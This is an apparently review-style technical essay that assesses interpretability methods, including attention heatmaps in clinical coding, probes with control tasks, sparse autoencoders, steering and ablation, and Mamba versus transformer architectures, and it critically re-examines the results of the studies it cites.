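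Gemini's highlights can't explain PLM-ICD's predictions, even though they look much better, because Gemini is a different model and selected its evidence after being given the code. Li and colleagues also trained a coding model to put its attention on the text that Gemini had selected. The trained model's match with the professionals rose by about one percentage point, and its coding accuracy stayed about the same. Such training can make a heatmap more convincing without making it more faithful, so a developer who uses it should repeat the removal tests.

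Some designers of clinical coding tools nevertheless present heatmaps as showing how the model reasons. *Optimising the paradigms of human AI collaborative clinical coding* describes a heatmap meant to help coders "better understand the inference logic". The evidence supports a more modest use, helping coders find relevant passages. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) points to promising results that Edin and colleagues obtained using gradient-based methods to explain predictions.

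### Measuring instruments and explanations

Researchers calibrate the attention heads in RXNMapper and the protein models much as they would a measuring instrument. They test many heads on cases with known answers, keep those that perform best, and measure the error on new cases. A user can then rely on the result about as much as the test accuracy justifies, without knowing what the head does for the model. The measured accuracy applies only to similar cases, so the fall in precision on unfamiliar proteins matters. The heads must also outperform simpler methods, which attention in the single-cell models did not do.

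Checking an explanation of one output requires a different kind of known answer, namely which text the model used. Suppose that a medical coding model assigns a heart failure code and its heatmap highlights "ejection fraction 25%". A physician can confirm that this passage supports the diagnosis, but the model might have assigned the code because the medication list includes furosemide, a common treatment for heart failure. Similar judgements about other patients, however many, can't show which passage the model used for this one. Testing that requires removing each passage from this patient's note and checking whether the model still assigns the code.

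## When does a readable concept count as knowledge the model uses?

Removing passages from a patient's note tests which text led to an output, but a claim about what the model represents needs other tests. Suppose a probe can predict from a model's residual vectors whether a note describes a patient with diabetes. A researcher might use this result to make any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

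| Claim | What else could explain the result | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The diagnosis can be decoded from the vectors | The probe memorised its training examples | New examples, and a control task with random labels |
| The vectors represent diabetes itself | The probe detects something that goes with diabetes, such as the word "insulin" or one hospital's style of writing | Comparison with a classifier that has only the words, and transfer to other wording and other hospitals |
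| The model uses this information | No later step draws on it | Changing the representation and observing the output |

### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed because the probe, rather than the model, has learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe, given enough examples, can learn any task from a representation that preserves all the information in the text.

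To measure this, they proposed control tasks, in which every word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. Suppose that the real task is to sort drug names by class. In the control task, "metformin" might always count as an antibiotic and "amoxicillin" as a painkiller. Nothing about the drugs helps to predict these labels, so the probe has to memorise them name by name. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

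$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang trained probes to recognise parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in ELMo, an early recurrent language model.

| Probe | Layer | Parts of speech, % correct | Random labels, % correct | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
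| Network with 10 hidden units | 1 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The three probes on layer 1 are equally accurate, but the largest did almost as well on random labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo represents. Accuracy is slightly higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, although selectivity, the gap between accuracy on real and random labels, is higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify each word more easily from layer 1, which helps it memorise the word's label.

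*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that control tasks wrongly attribute success on random labels to the probe alone, since a representation that makes words easy to identify also helps. In that study, one kind of probe scored 74.5% on random labels and looked the least selective, but another test had pointed to the opposite conclusion.

A good control tests for the shortcut a probe is most likely to take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether inserting a vector from a model's written reasoning will lead the model to the right answer. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a vector's position. The paper therefore also trains control probes on labels shuffled among vectors from the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average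 of 0.28 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

Lei and Cooper's probes for the periodic table could use a similar control. One could assign each element to a random group and retrain the probe. If it predicted the random groups as well as it had predicted the real ones, it would only have memorised the elements.

### A probe for the strength of evidence

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tested all three claims by asking whether models represent how well supported a medical statement is. He collected 20,611 statements whose supporting evidence was graded high, moderate, low or very low. He then trained probes on the vector at each statement's last token in 22 models, which ranged from 0.6 billion to 70 billion parameters.

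The probes could read the grade in every model. Their median AUC was 71.8%, where chance is 50%, and the lowest was 69.5%. With shuffled labels, the median was 44.8%. But when he asked the models to state the grade, they were right only 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among four grades, and giving them eight worked examples did not help. The probes were right 47% of the time. He concludes that the models carry a signal about evidence that they do not express.

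The difference in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because 1,501 of the 3,093 test statements had the grade "low", and a classifier that always answered "low" would be right 48.5% of the time. Rank correlation with the true grade is a fairer measure, and it is still higher for the probes (0.34) than for the stated grades (−0.03).

The models' answers may also have reflected a different standard from the one used for the labels. About 96% of the graded statements came from a database of randomised trials, where the grade depended on how a trial's automatically estimated risk of bias ranked among the others. The probes learned this scale from more than 14,000 examples, while the models had at most eight. It would be sensible for a model to base its answer on whether other trials agree with a finding, but these labels do not measure that agreement.

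The case that the vectors represent evidence strength itself is much weaker. A classifier that used only the words and character sequences in each statement had an AUC of 78.9%, higher than the probe's on any model. Adding the models' vectors to this word-based score made the predictions worse in all 22 cases. With the word-based score held constant, the probes' correlation with the grade fell to 0.11 and was not significant in any model. The signal doesn't seem to go beyond vocabulary, though it is more than length, hedging and rare words, since a classifier based on those three did 11 points worse than the probes.

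The smallest model did best, with an AUC of 75.7%. Tayebi Arasteh suggests that small models stay closer to surface word statistics, which a linear probe can read directly.

The probes also failed to transfer. The statements came with three grading schemes, one each for preventive care, community health programmes and the trial database. Probes trained on two schemes and tested on the third had a median AUC of 52.0%, about chance. On new medical topics, the median was 58.0%, with AUCs ranging from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores were on topics whose statements all came from a single source, so the probe could succeed by recognising the source.

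Another test shows how a direction for one concept can predict a second concept because the two are correlated in the data. In the full collection, the direction for evidence strength also predicted whether a statement was true, with an AUC of 84.2%. When Tayebi Arasteh balanced the data so that evidence grade and truth were unrelated, the AUC fell to 50.4%. He concludes that models represent the two separately. However, a probe could read the grade almost perfectly in the balanced data, probably because the high-grade and low-grade statements came from different sources. The direction may have represented the source, in which case we can infer little about evidence strength from the direction's independence from truth.

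A probe could still help flag weakly supported statements for review. It identified them with an AUC of 69.2%, but the author acknowledges that an ordinary text classifier does about as well.

### What a trained probe adds

A probe can outperform the model it reads from. In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) studied models that answer questions about medical images by choosing from a few options, usually yes and no. They compared the models' own answers with those of a probe on the vector at the last token of the prompt. They trained the probe on up to 1,000 questions with known answers and left the models unchanged.

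Across three models and three datasets, the written answers were right 59.8% of the time on average. Choosing the option the model gave the highest probability raised accuracy to 64.4%, and the probes reached 78.6%. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is often getting the model to express what it already represents.

But a probe trained on 1,000 answered questions may add knowledge of its own, such as which answers tend to go with which wordings or which option is usually correct in a dataset. To test whether the image mattered, the researchers retrained some probes with a blank image or with an image from another question. SLAKE and VQA-RAD are mainly radiology datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

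| Method | Llama 3.2, SLAKE | Llama 3.2, VQA-RAD | Qwen3-VL 8B, SLAKE | Qwen3-VL 8B, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own answer, correct image | 69.9 | 68.1 | 76.6 | 69.6 |
| Probe, correct image | 82.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 | 75.3 |
| Probe, blank image | 67.2 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 68.4 |
| Probe, wrong image | 66.5 | 65.8 | 65.8 | 69.1 |

The probe is 7 to 16 points more accurate with the correct image than with a blank one, so the vectors contain useful visual information. But on VQA-RAD, a probe given a blank image did about as well as the model did with the real one. The probe's lead over the model therefore doesn't measure only visual knowledge that the model fails to express.

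The paper reports no such control for PATH-VQA, the pathology dataset on which the probes had their largest lead. There, Qwen3-VL 8B was right 58.6% of the time and its probe 86.2%. According to *PathVQA* (2020), which introduced the dataset, its yes and no answers are almost equally common, so always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time. But a partly automatic process generated the questions and may have left patterns in their wording.

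Other medical image tests vary in how well a model can score from the questions alone. In *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro averaged 53.5% on pathology questions without the images, far above random guessing. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only medical model scored 55.3% on questions about chest X-rays, compared with 52.0% for always answering "no".

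Transfer between datasets gives another reason for caution. These results are for InternVL3, a model with one billion parameters. OmniMedVQA covers eight types of medical image.

| Source of the answer | PATH-VQA, % correct | SLAKE, % correct | VQA-RAD, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on PATH-VQA | 82.2 | 57.4 | 57.4 |
| Probe trained on SLAKE | 63.0 | 83.1 | 58.9 |
| Probe trained on VQA-RAD | 61.4 | 75.2 | 72.6 |
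| Probe trained on OmniMedVQA | 55.4 | 72.3 | 61.6 |
| Model's own answer | 62.8 | 75.7 | 65.0 |

Each probe beats the model on the dataset the probe learned from, but on a different dataset the model's own answers are better in eight of nine cases, and in seven of nine for a Qwen model with two billion parameters. Probes on LLaVA usually keep their lead, but LLaVA's own answers are close to guessing. A probe that had found a general signal for the right answer should have kept more of its advantage, even though some loss is expected because a microscope slide looks nothing like an X-ray.

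The fairest comparison gives the model the same training as the probe. Nourbakhsh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on each dataset, then trained probes on up to 1,000 of the same examples. On PATH-VQA, the fine-tuned models answered as accurately as the probes, so most of the original gap on pathology questions probably arose because only the probes had been trained on the task. On SLAKE and VQA-RAD, the probes were still more accurate, by about 5 and 11 points. For radiology questions, the vectors therefore seem to contain information that does not appear even in the fine-tuned models' answers.

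### Two methods that failed their checks

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried two established methods for finding out how models represent abstraction, such as the fact that a Labradoodle is a dog. They concluded that neither method could answer the question.

The first method is to look for attention heads that link related words, such as "Labradoodle" and "dog". Abdelhalim and colleagues found that by the middle layers, the vector at a word's position no longer closely resembled the word's original embedding. They also shuffled the embeddings, swapped positions and added noise to the attention scores, and the attention maps still appeared to follow linguistic structure.

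The second finding is a good reason not to trust maps just because they look right, but it doesn't undermine tests that score a head against annotated grammar and a fixed-distance rule, as Clark and colleagues did with BERT. The first finding is also less decisive than it sounds, because Brunner and colleagues could still identify most words from the vectors in BERT's last layer.

The other method uses words' embeddings to predict properties that people associate with the words, such as "has fur". If the predictions are good, researchers often conclude that the embeddings contain this knowledge. Abdelhalim and colleagues repeated the predictions with shuffled properties and random values. They also predicted each list of properties from itself to find the highest score the method could reach. The scores are F1 for the first two lists and a rank correlation for the third.

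| List of properties | Real properties | Highest possible | Shuffled properties | Random values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae, 541 concepts | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan, 4,436 concepts | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Binder, 535 concepts | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

The paper reports that shuffled properties scored nearly as well as real ones, but in its figures the shuffled scores are less than half as high. The embeddings predict real properties better than shuffled ones, but a control is still necessary because even meaningless data scored 0.30.

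In a more damaging check, the researchers replaced the categories in the McRae list with random ones, so that a dog might no longer count as an animal. The score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. The overall score therefore cannot establish whether the embeddings contain the right categories, because categories are only some of the properties that count towards it. Scoring the category predictions separately would be a better test. The experiment also used only the input embeddings, so it does not show what deeper layers represent.

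### Sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers cannot check a sparse autoencoder's features against one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that features that capture real concepts should help with practical tasks. They tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines.

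For each task, the researchers trained a probe on the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They also trained five standard types of classifier directly on the residual vectors of Gemma 2 9B. They then selected the method that did best on validation data and tested it on new data. Including the autoencoder probes among the candidates made the average result slightly worse. The autoencoder probes brought no average improvement with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and beat the standard methods on only 2.2% of the datasets.

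Bricken and others had earlier found a slight advantage for autoencoders when the probe could use features from every token instead of just the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the autoencoders' share of wins rose to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% when the standard methods could also use every token, so much of the apparent advantage had come from comparing autoencoders with methods limited to the last token.

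A feature's label needs testing because it can be broader than what the feature detects. One feature, labelled "mentions of living rooms", identified sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99. When researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64, and the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all. The feature represented an English expression more than the idea of a living room.

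Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's writing from human writing with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, AI texts more often ended in a full stop and human texts in a space. The researchers found this flaw in the data by inspecting the feature, though they could also find it by checking which tokens most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

Autoencoders have had mixed results in steering too. According to Vaidyanathan and colleagues, *AxBench* (2025) found that prompting and mean-difference directions beat autoencoders at steering models and detecting concepts. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) replies that autoencoders can outperform simple baselines, using the AxBench ratings on two layers of Gemma 2 9B. Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that the autoencoder's directions steered better than mean differences in their own tests on hospital notes.

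Critics also object that two autoencoders trained on the same model from different random starting points can learn different features. If so, a particular feature may depend as much on the autoencoder as on the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues partly addressed this objection by training a new autoencoder on a medical model and comparing its directions for 17 disease groups with those from the existing autoencoder. The average cosine similarity was 0.835. But each direction combines many features, so it could stay stable even if the individual features changed.

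Kantamneni and colleagues also cite work by Heap and others reporting that autoencoders can find interpretable features in transformers with random weights. An untrained network still gives "diabetes" a different embedding from "asthma", so an autoencoder could find a feature that responds only to "diabetes" even though the network has learned nothing about the disease. Before attributing a feature to training, researchers should run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model.

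The features may still be useful. Kantamneni and colleagues describe classification as an indirect test, since a classifier using even a perfect list of the model's concepts might do little better than a probe that can use the whole vector. For someone with labelled examples of a known concept, a simple probe is a better starting point. An autoencoder is more useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label, which then need the same tests as any other concept.

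### Testing whether the model uses a concept

Even a signal that transfers well may have no effect on what the model does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a study by Elazar and others in which a probe could find information that had no effect on the model's behaviour. They also cite work by Hase and others showing that the best place to edit a concept is not necessarily where it is easiest to read.

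To test whether six models use the direction for evidence strength, Tayebi Arasteh steered them along it and measured how certain their answers sounded. The direction had a larger effect than random directions in three models and a smaller effect in the other three, so he found no sign that it controls how certain the models sound. Steering the molecule model along its bond-counting direction had similarly little effect, although the probe for bond counts was much more accurate than the one for evidence strength.

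To test whether a model relies on a direction in ordinary use, a researcher can remove it. If $\phi$ is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new vector is

$$\tilde{h} = h - (\phi \cdot h)\,\phi$$

For example, removing the direction (1, 0) from the vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). The researcher should then train a new probe to check that the concept is gone, since the model may also represent it along other directions. If it is gone and the model had been using it, answers that depend on the concept should get worse, while unrelated answers should stay about the same. Removing a random direction instead should harm the concept-dependent answers less.

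Steering experiments need similar comparisons, such as the random and wrong-group directions that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used for diseases. Without them, a change in the output may only mean that the intervention disturbed the model.

A negative result is harder to interpret. The model may not use the concept, or later layers may use it through a direction that the probe missed. The model may also have used the concept before the layer where the researcher intervened. Repeating the test at several layers, and with directions found in different ways, makes the last two explanations less likely but cannot fully rule them out.

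## Are transformers easier to inspect than models without self-attention?

Testing whether self-attention makes models more interpretable requires comparing transformers with models that lack it. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) gives the usual argument that transformers have explicit attention matrices that can help explain an output, while Mamba, a recurrent alternative, has nothing as accessible. Like transformers, Mamba has a residual stream, so comparing the two architectures helps separate the contribution of self-attention from that of the residual stream.

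### A memory of fixed size

A transformer stores the keys and values of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the text. A recurrent model keeps a state, a set of numbers whose size never changes, and updates it at each token. Mamba belongs to a recent family of recurrent networks called state-space models. For a single channel, one of the many number streams that a layer processes in parallel, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write the update as

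$$s_t = A_t\, s_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, s_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at token $t$, $s_t$ is the state and $y_t$ is the output. $A_t$ determines how much of the old state the layer keeps, $B_t$ how strongly the new token affects the state, and $C_t$ what the layer reads from it. Mamba adjusts all three to the current input. In the following invented example, the state is a single number.

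| Token | Input | Share of old state kept | Strength of entry | New state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patient | 1 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| metformin | 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.1 |
| for | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 3.79 |

If $C_t$ is 1 at "for", the output is 3.79. Of that, 3.6 came from "metformin", but this contribution can't be identified from the output alone. A transformer would have a separate weight for each earlier word, and the score used to compute each weight would depend only on the vectors at the two positions. In Mamba, the link between two words also depends on every word between them. If there were ten more words between "metformin" and "for", and 0.9 of the state were kept at each, the share of "metformin" that reaches "for" would fall from 0.9 to 0.31.

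### Tools that need only the residual stream

Probes, steering and sparse autoencoders don't use attention weights. They need a vector at each layer, which Mamba also provides.

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, compared a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters to a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. They fine-tuned both to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". Then they trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob", to see whether the right answer was still readable when the model gave a wrong one. Three standard linear probes had average AUCs of 0.72–0.78 on Mamba and 0.66–0.75 on the transformer. The probes clearly did not need self-attention, but Mamba's lead is not very meaningful, since almost half of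 it for one of the probes came from multiplication, one of the eleven tasks.

Steering worked on both models too, but it changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in the transformer. Paulo and colleagues could also steer Mamba by adding a vector to its state, which is not possible in a transformer. A recurrent layer carries all its information from distant text through the state, so a researcher has one compact object to inspect or change.

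Methods for locating facts in transformers also worked on Mamba, which has no self-attention. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) gave a Mamba model prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", replaced the name with "Pelé", and restored the original activations one place at a time. Across 400 facts, restoration mattered most at the last token of the name in the early and middle layers, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. Earlier studies had found the same pattern in transformers.

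Sharma and colleagues could also insert false facts by slightly changing one weight matrix, and the changes usually held when they reworded the prompt. They then tested whether a linear formula could replace the model's computation for facts of a given kind. The formula gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 kinds of fact in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia, a transformer of similar size. But the transformer's feed-forward outputs had their effect at the name and not at the end of the prompt, while no component of Mamba specialised so clearly.

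In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on every layer of a small Mamba model and a small Pythia model to compare what the two architectures represent. For each Pythia feature, they searched for the Mamba feature whose activity correlated most closely with its own over a million tokens.

| Where they searched for the match | Average best correlation |
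|---|---|
| Mamba | 0.74 |
| A second Pythia model, trained from a different random start | 0.76 |
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the architecture reduced the correlation only slightly more than retraining the same architecture did. Matching features also tended to appear at the same relative depth. The comparison favours Mamba somewhat, because it has 24 layers to Pythia's 12, so the search had twice as many candidates. The closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix, which any two models with the same tokenizer might develop. More complex features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (Nagaraj, 2026) also found no systematic divergence between a small Mamba model and a smaller Pythia model.

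Models with similar features can still compute differently. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) compared circuits in Mamba and a transformer and reported a similarity of 0.78 for their activations but only 0.23 for their function. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tested models on recalling which value belongs to a key. Transformers solved the task by induction, storing each association as it appeared in the text. Mamba was almost as accurate, but it seemed to compute the association only at the last token, in a single layer. However, Wang and colleagues found induction circuits in their pretrained Mamba model, so the mechanism may depend on training as well as architecture.

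### Attention maps for Mamba

The missing weights can be reconstructed, because Mamba's state update is linear. Ali and colleagues wrote out the whole sequence of updates and collected everything that multiplies the input at token $j$ in the output at token $i$:

$$\tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = C_i \left(\prod_{k=j+1}^{i} A_k\right) B_j$$

In the example, the weights at "for" are 0.09 for "patient", 0.9 for "metformin" and 0.1 for "for" itself. Multiplying each weight by its input and adding the results gives 3.79 again. Unlike attention weights, these weights need not add up to 1 and can be negative.

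Mamba also has far more of these matrices than a transformer. A small vision version of Mamba has 384 per layer, one for each channel, while a comparable transformer has three, one for each head. Each channel's matrix is a sum of separate matrices, one for each number in the channel's state. There are too many to inspect one by one, so Ali and colleagues averaged them.

They tested the averaged maps on image classifiers by blacking out parts of each image, once starting with the most relevant parts and once starting with the least relevant. The table gives the difference in average accuracy between the two orders, in percentage points, calculated from their results. A larger difference means a better ranking of the parts by relevance.

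| Method | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| Attention rollout | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 23.0 | 32.7 |

The derived maps are about as useful as a transformer's when rollout combines the layers, but less useful with the gradient method, which Ali and colleagues adapted from a method for transformers. They warn against using such scores to rank architectures by explainability, because the models may react differently to blacked-out patches.

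The reconstruction leaves out the Mamba layer's convolution, which mixes each token with a few tokens just before it, ahead of the state update. A large weight on "metformin" may therefore partly reflect "takes". *Towards Universality* found that Mamba often writes information about a token into the state at the next position, so a reader who takes the derived map literally could be off by one word.

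This mixing makes it hard to cut a single link. In a transformer, a researcher can stop one head from moving information from "metformin" to "for" by setting one attention weight to zero. Sharma and colleagues found the equivalent difficult in Mamba, because the convolution and the nonlinear step after it entangle neighbouring tokens. They could only stop a token from sending information to *all* later tokens, which also disturbed the positions in between. As a result, they couldn't determine what the last position does, which an earlier study had done for transformers. The ability to cut one connection at a time is an advantage of self-attention, and it is more useful than the ability to look at the weights.

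*LaTIM* (2025) scores each token's contribution in Mamba by adapting transformer methods that measure contribution instead of attention. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) describes a "state sink" in Mamba-2, similar to the attention sinks in transformers, where a gate that controls the state responds disproportionately to line breaks and the start of the text. Units other than the most active ones could also be responsible, so picking out the most active units is no more reliable in Mamba than in a transformer.

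### Hybrid models

Many recent hybrid models combine a few attention layers with more recurrent layers, so that processing long texts takes less computation. Disabling attention heads shows that these models depend on attention to find information in the prompt. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling nine heads in the hybrid Zamba2-7B reduced its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, from 64.3% to 34.9%, where guessing would give 25%. Its score on tasks that test stored knowledge stayed at 70%. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that hybrids could still retrieve almost perfectly with as few as 15% of their attention heads but failed with none, and concludes that the recurrent layers do not contribute to retrieval.

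A lookup in a hybrid model can depend on both its attention layers and its recurrent layers. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a list of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, the attention layer that performs the lookup normally gives 83% of its attention to the right entry. When the researchers removed the output of the three recurrent layers just before it, that share fell to 6%. The model still answered every question correctly, because later attention layers compensated.

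To test what those recurrent layers do, the researchers took their output at the last token of a prompt about one key and inserted it into a prompt about another key with the same list. The model then gave the first key's value in 99% of cases. Transplanting the output of any other group of recurrent layers had no effect. The attention layer's map shows which entry it reads, but the recurrent layers determine which entry it looks for.

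In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) found the same division of labour on two-step questions. For example, a model told that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden has to identify Alice before it can say where the ball is. In the hybrid model Nemotron-H, recurrent layers carried this intermediate result forward. Attention layers accounted for 95% of the step that turned it into an answer, although they make up only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens.

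However, attention maps can miss part of the retrieval. Kale and colleagues replaced a fact stored in the memory of the recurrent layers that come after a hybrid's final attention layer. In four of seven hybrids, this shifted the answer towards the new fact, multiplying its odds by 1.3 to 2.7. Attention maps can't show this step because it doesn't involve an attention layer.

### Unequal research effort

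Transformers also benefit from years of research that other architectures have not received. In 2024, Sharma and colleagues found only a few studies that tried to interpret Mamba, and they tested the largest Mamba model available, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Paulo and colleagues left circuit tracing to future work. Researchers designed most of the available tools for transformers and then adapted them for other architectures, so a weaker result on Mamba may be due to the tool. A fairer test, which none of these studies ran, would give two teams the same amount of time to explain the same behaviour in matched models, then compare how well each explanation predicts what happens when the model or its input changes.

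### Transformers with few weights

Ordinary training teaches a model to predict text well but does nothing to keep its computations simple, so some researchers change the training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

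They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

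The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron in the first feed-forward layer responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit fully explains this attention map, including why the head attends to the opening mark and what information it takes from it.

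Another circuit detects whether a list is nested inside another list, and so needs two closing brackets. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence of understanding than a readable diagram, because they used the explanation to predict an error that nobody had yet observed.

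Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their representations. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

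*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial share of the remaining weights can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. A replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the circuits do not match the models' computations. This could happen because the search keeps any set of components that performs the task, even if the full model combines them differently. Gao and colleagues showed that removing a circuit severely damages performance on its task, so the components matter, but they acknowledge that fixing the other components at their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

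Another reason for caution is that simplifying one part of a model may move its complexity elsewhere. According to Barez and colleagues, an earlier method used an activation function called SoLU to make individual neurons respond to fewer concepts, but the normalisation step let the model keep some of its superposition in another form.

### Fewer attention links

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, start with a finished model and remove attention links instead of weights. They add a gate $g_{ij}$, either 0 or 1, to every link between two tokens:

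$$o_i = \sum_j g_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Further training then minimises the number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a set limit. Because the gates act after the softmax, the remaining weights don't have to add up to 1. A head with nothing relevant to read can close all its gates, so it should no longer need an attention sink.

| Measure | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
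| Attention links still in use | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Loss before | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Target loss after | 3.50 | 2.29 |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the targets. The paper describes performance as preserved, but loss increases of 0.02 and 0.04 raise perplexity by about 2% and 4%. These increases are small compared with the drawbacks of weight-sparse training.

When copying a sequence of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed nine heads to account for 90% of its preference for the right letter, compared with 61 in the original. Across all tasks and both models, the sparse circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to explain. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the influence from "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than 40 in the original model. Computing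 which heads were responsible took minutes instead of hours.

The simpler circuits belong to the retrained model. If the original needed 61 heads to copy the letters and the new one needs nine, retraining has changed how the model does the task, even though its outputs are similar. An auditor would have to check that the two work the same way before using the sparse version to explain an output of the original. A hospital could avoid this problem by using the sparse version instead. Even then, a map with few links would not show what the value vectors carry, and Draye and colleagues caution against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

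### Gated attention

Gated attention makes attention maps cleaner and also improves performance. The Qwen team at Alibaba, in Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output $o$ by a gate that depends on the residual vector $h$ at the current token:

$$o' = o \odot \sigma(hW)$$

The function $\sigma$ keeps every entry of the gate between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. With these gates, heads rely less on attention sinks, and the first token's average share of attention fell from 46.7% to 4.8%.

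In a model with 15 billion parameters, the gate reduced perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76 and raised the MMLU score from 58.8% to 60.8%. It added 201 million parameters, but using the same number for extra heads reduced perplexity only to 5.95. A simpler version with one gate value per head added 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.79. The gates increased running time by less than 2%.

Qiu and colleagues did not test whether the maps became better explanations. A map is easier to read without the bright column at the first token, but it also leaves out the gate, in addition to the other factors it already omitted. Suppose a head gives "metformin" a weight of 0.67 and the head's gate is 0.1. The word's value vector is then scaled by only 0.067, while the map still shows 0.67. If each head has one gate value, a researcher can correct the weight by multiplying it by that value. The version that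 performed best has a separate gate value for every entry of the head's output, so no single number can correct the weight.
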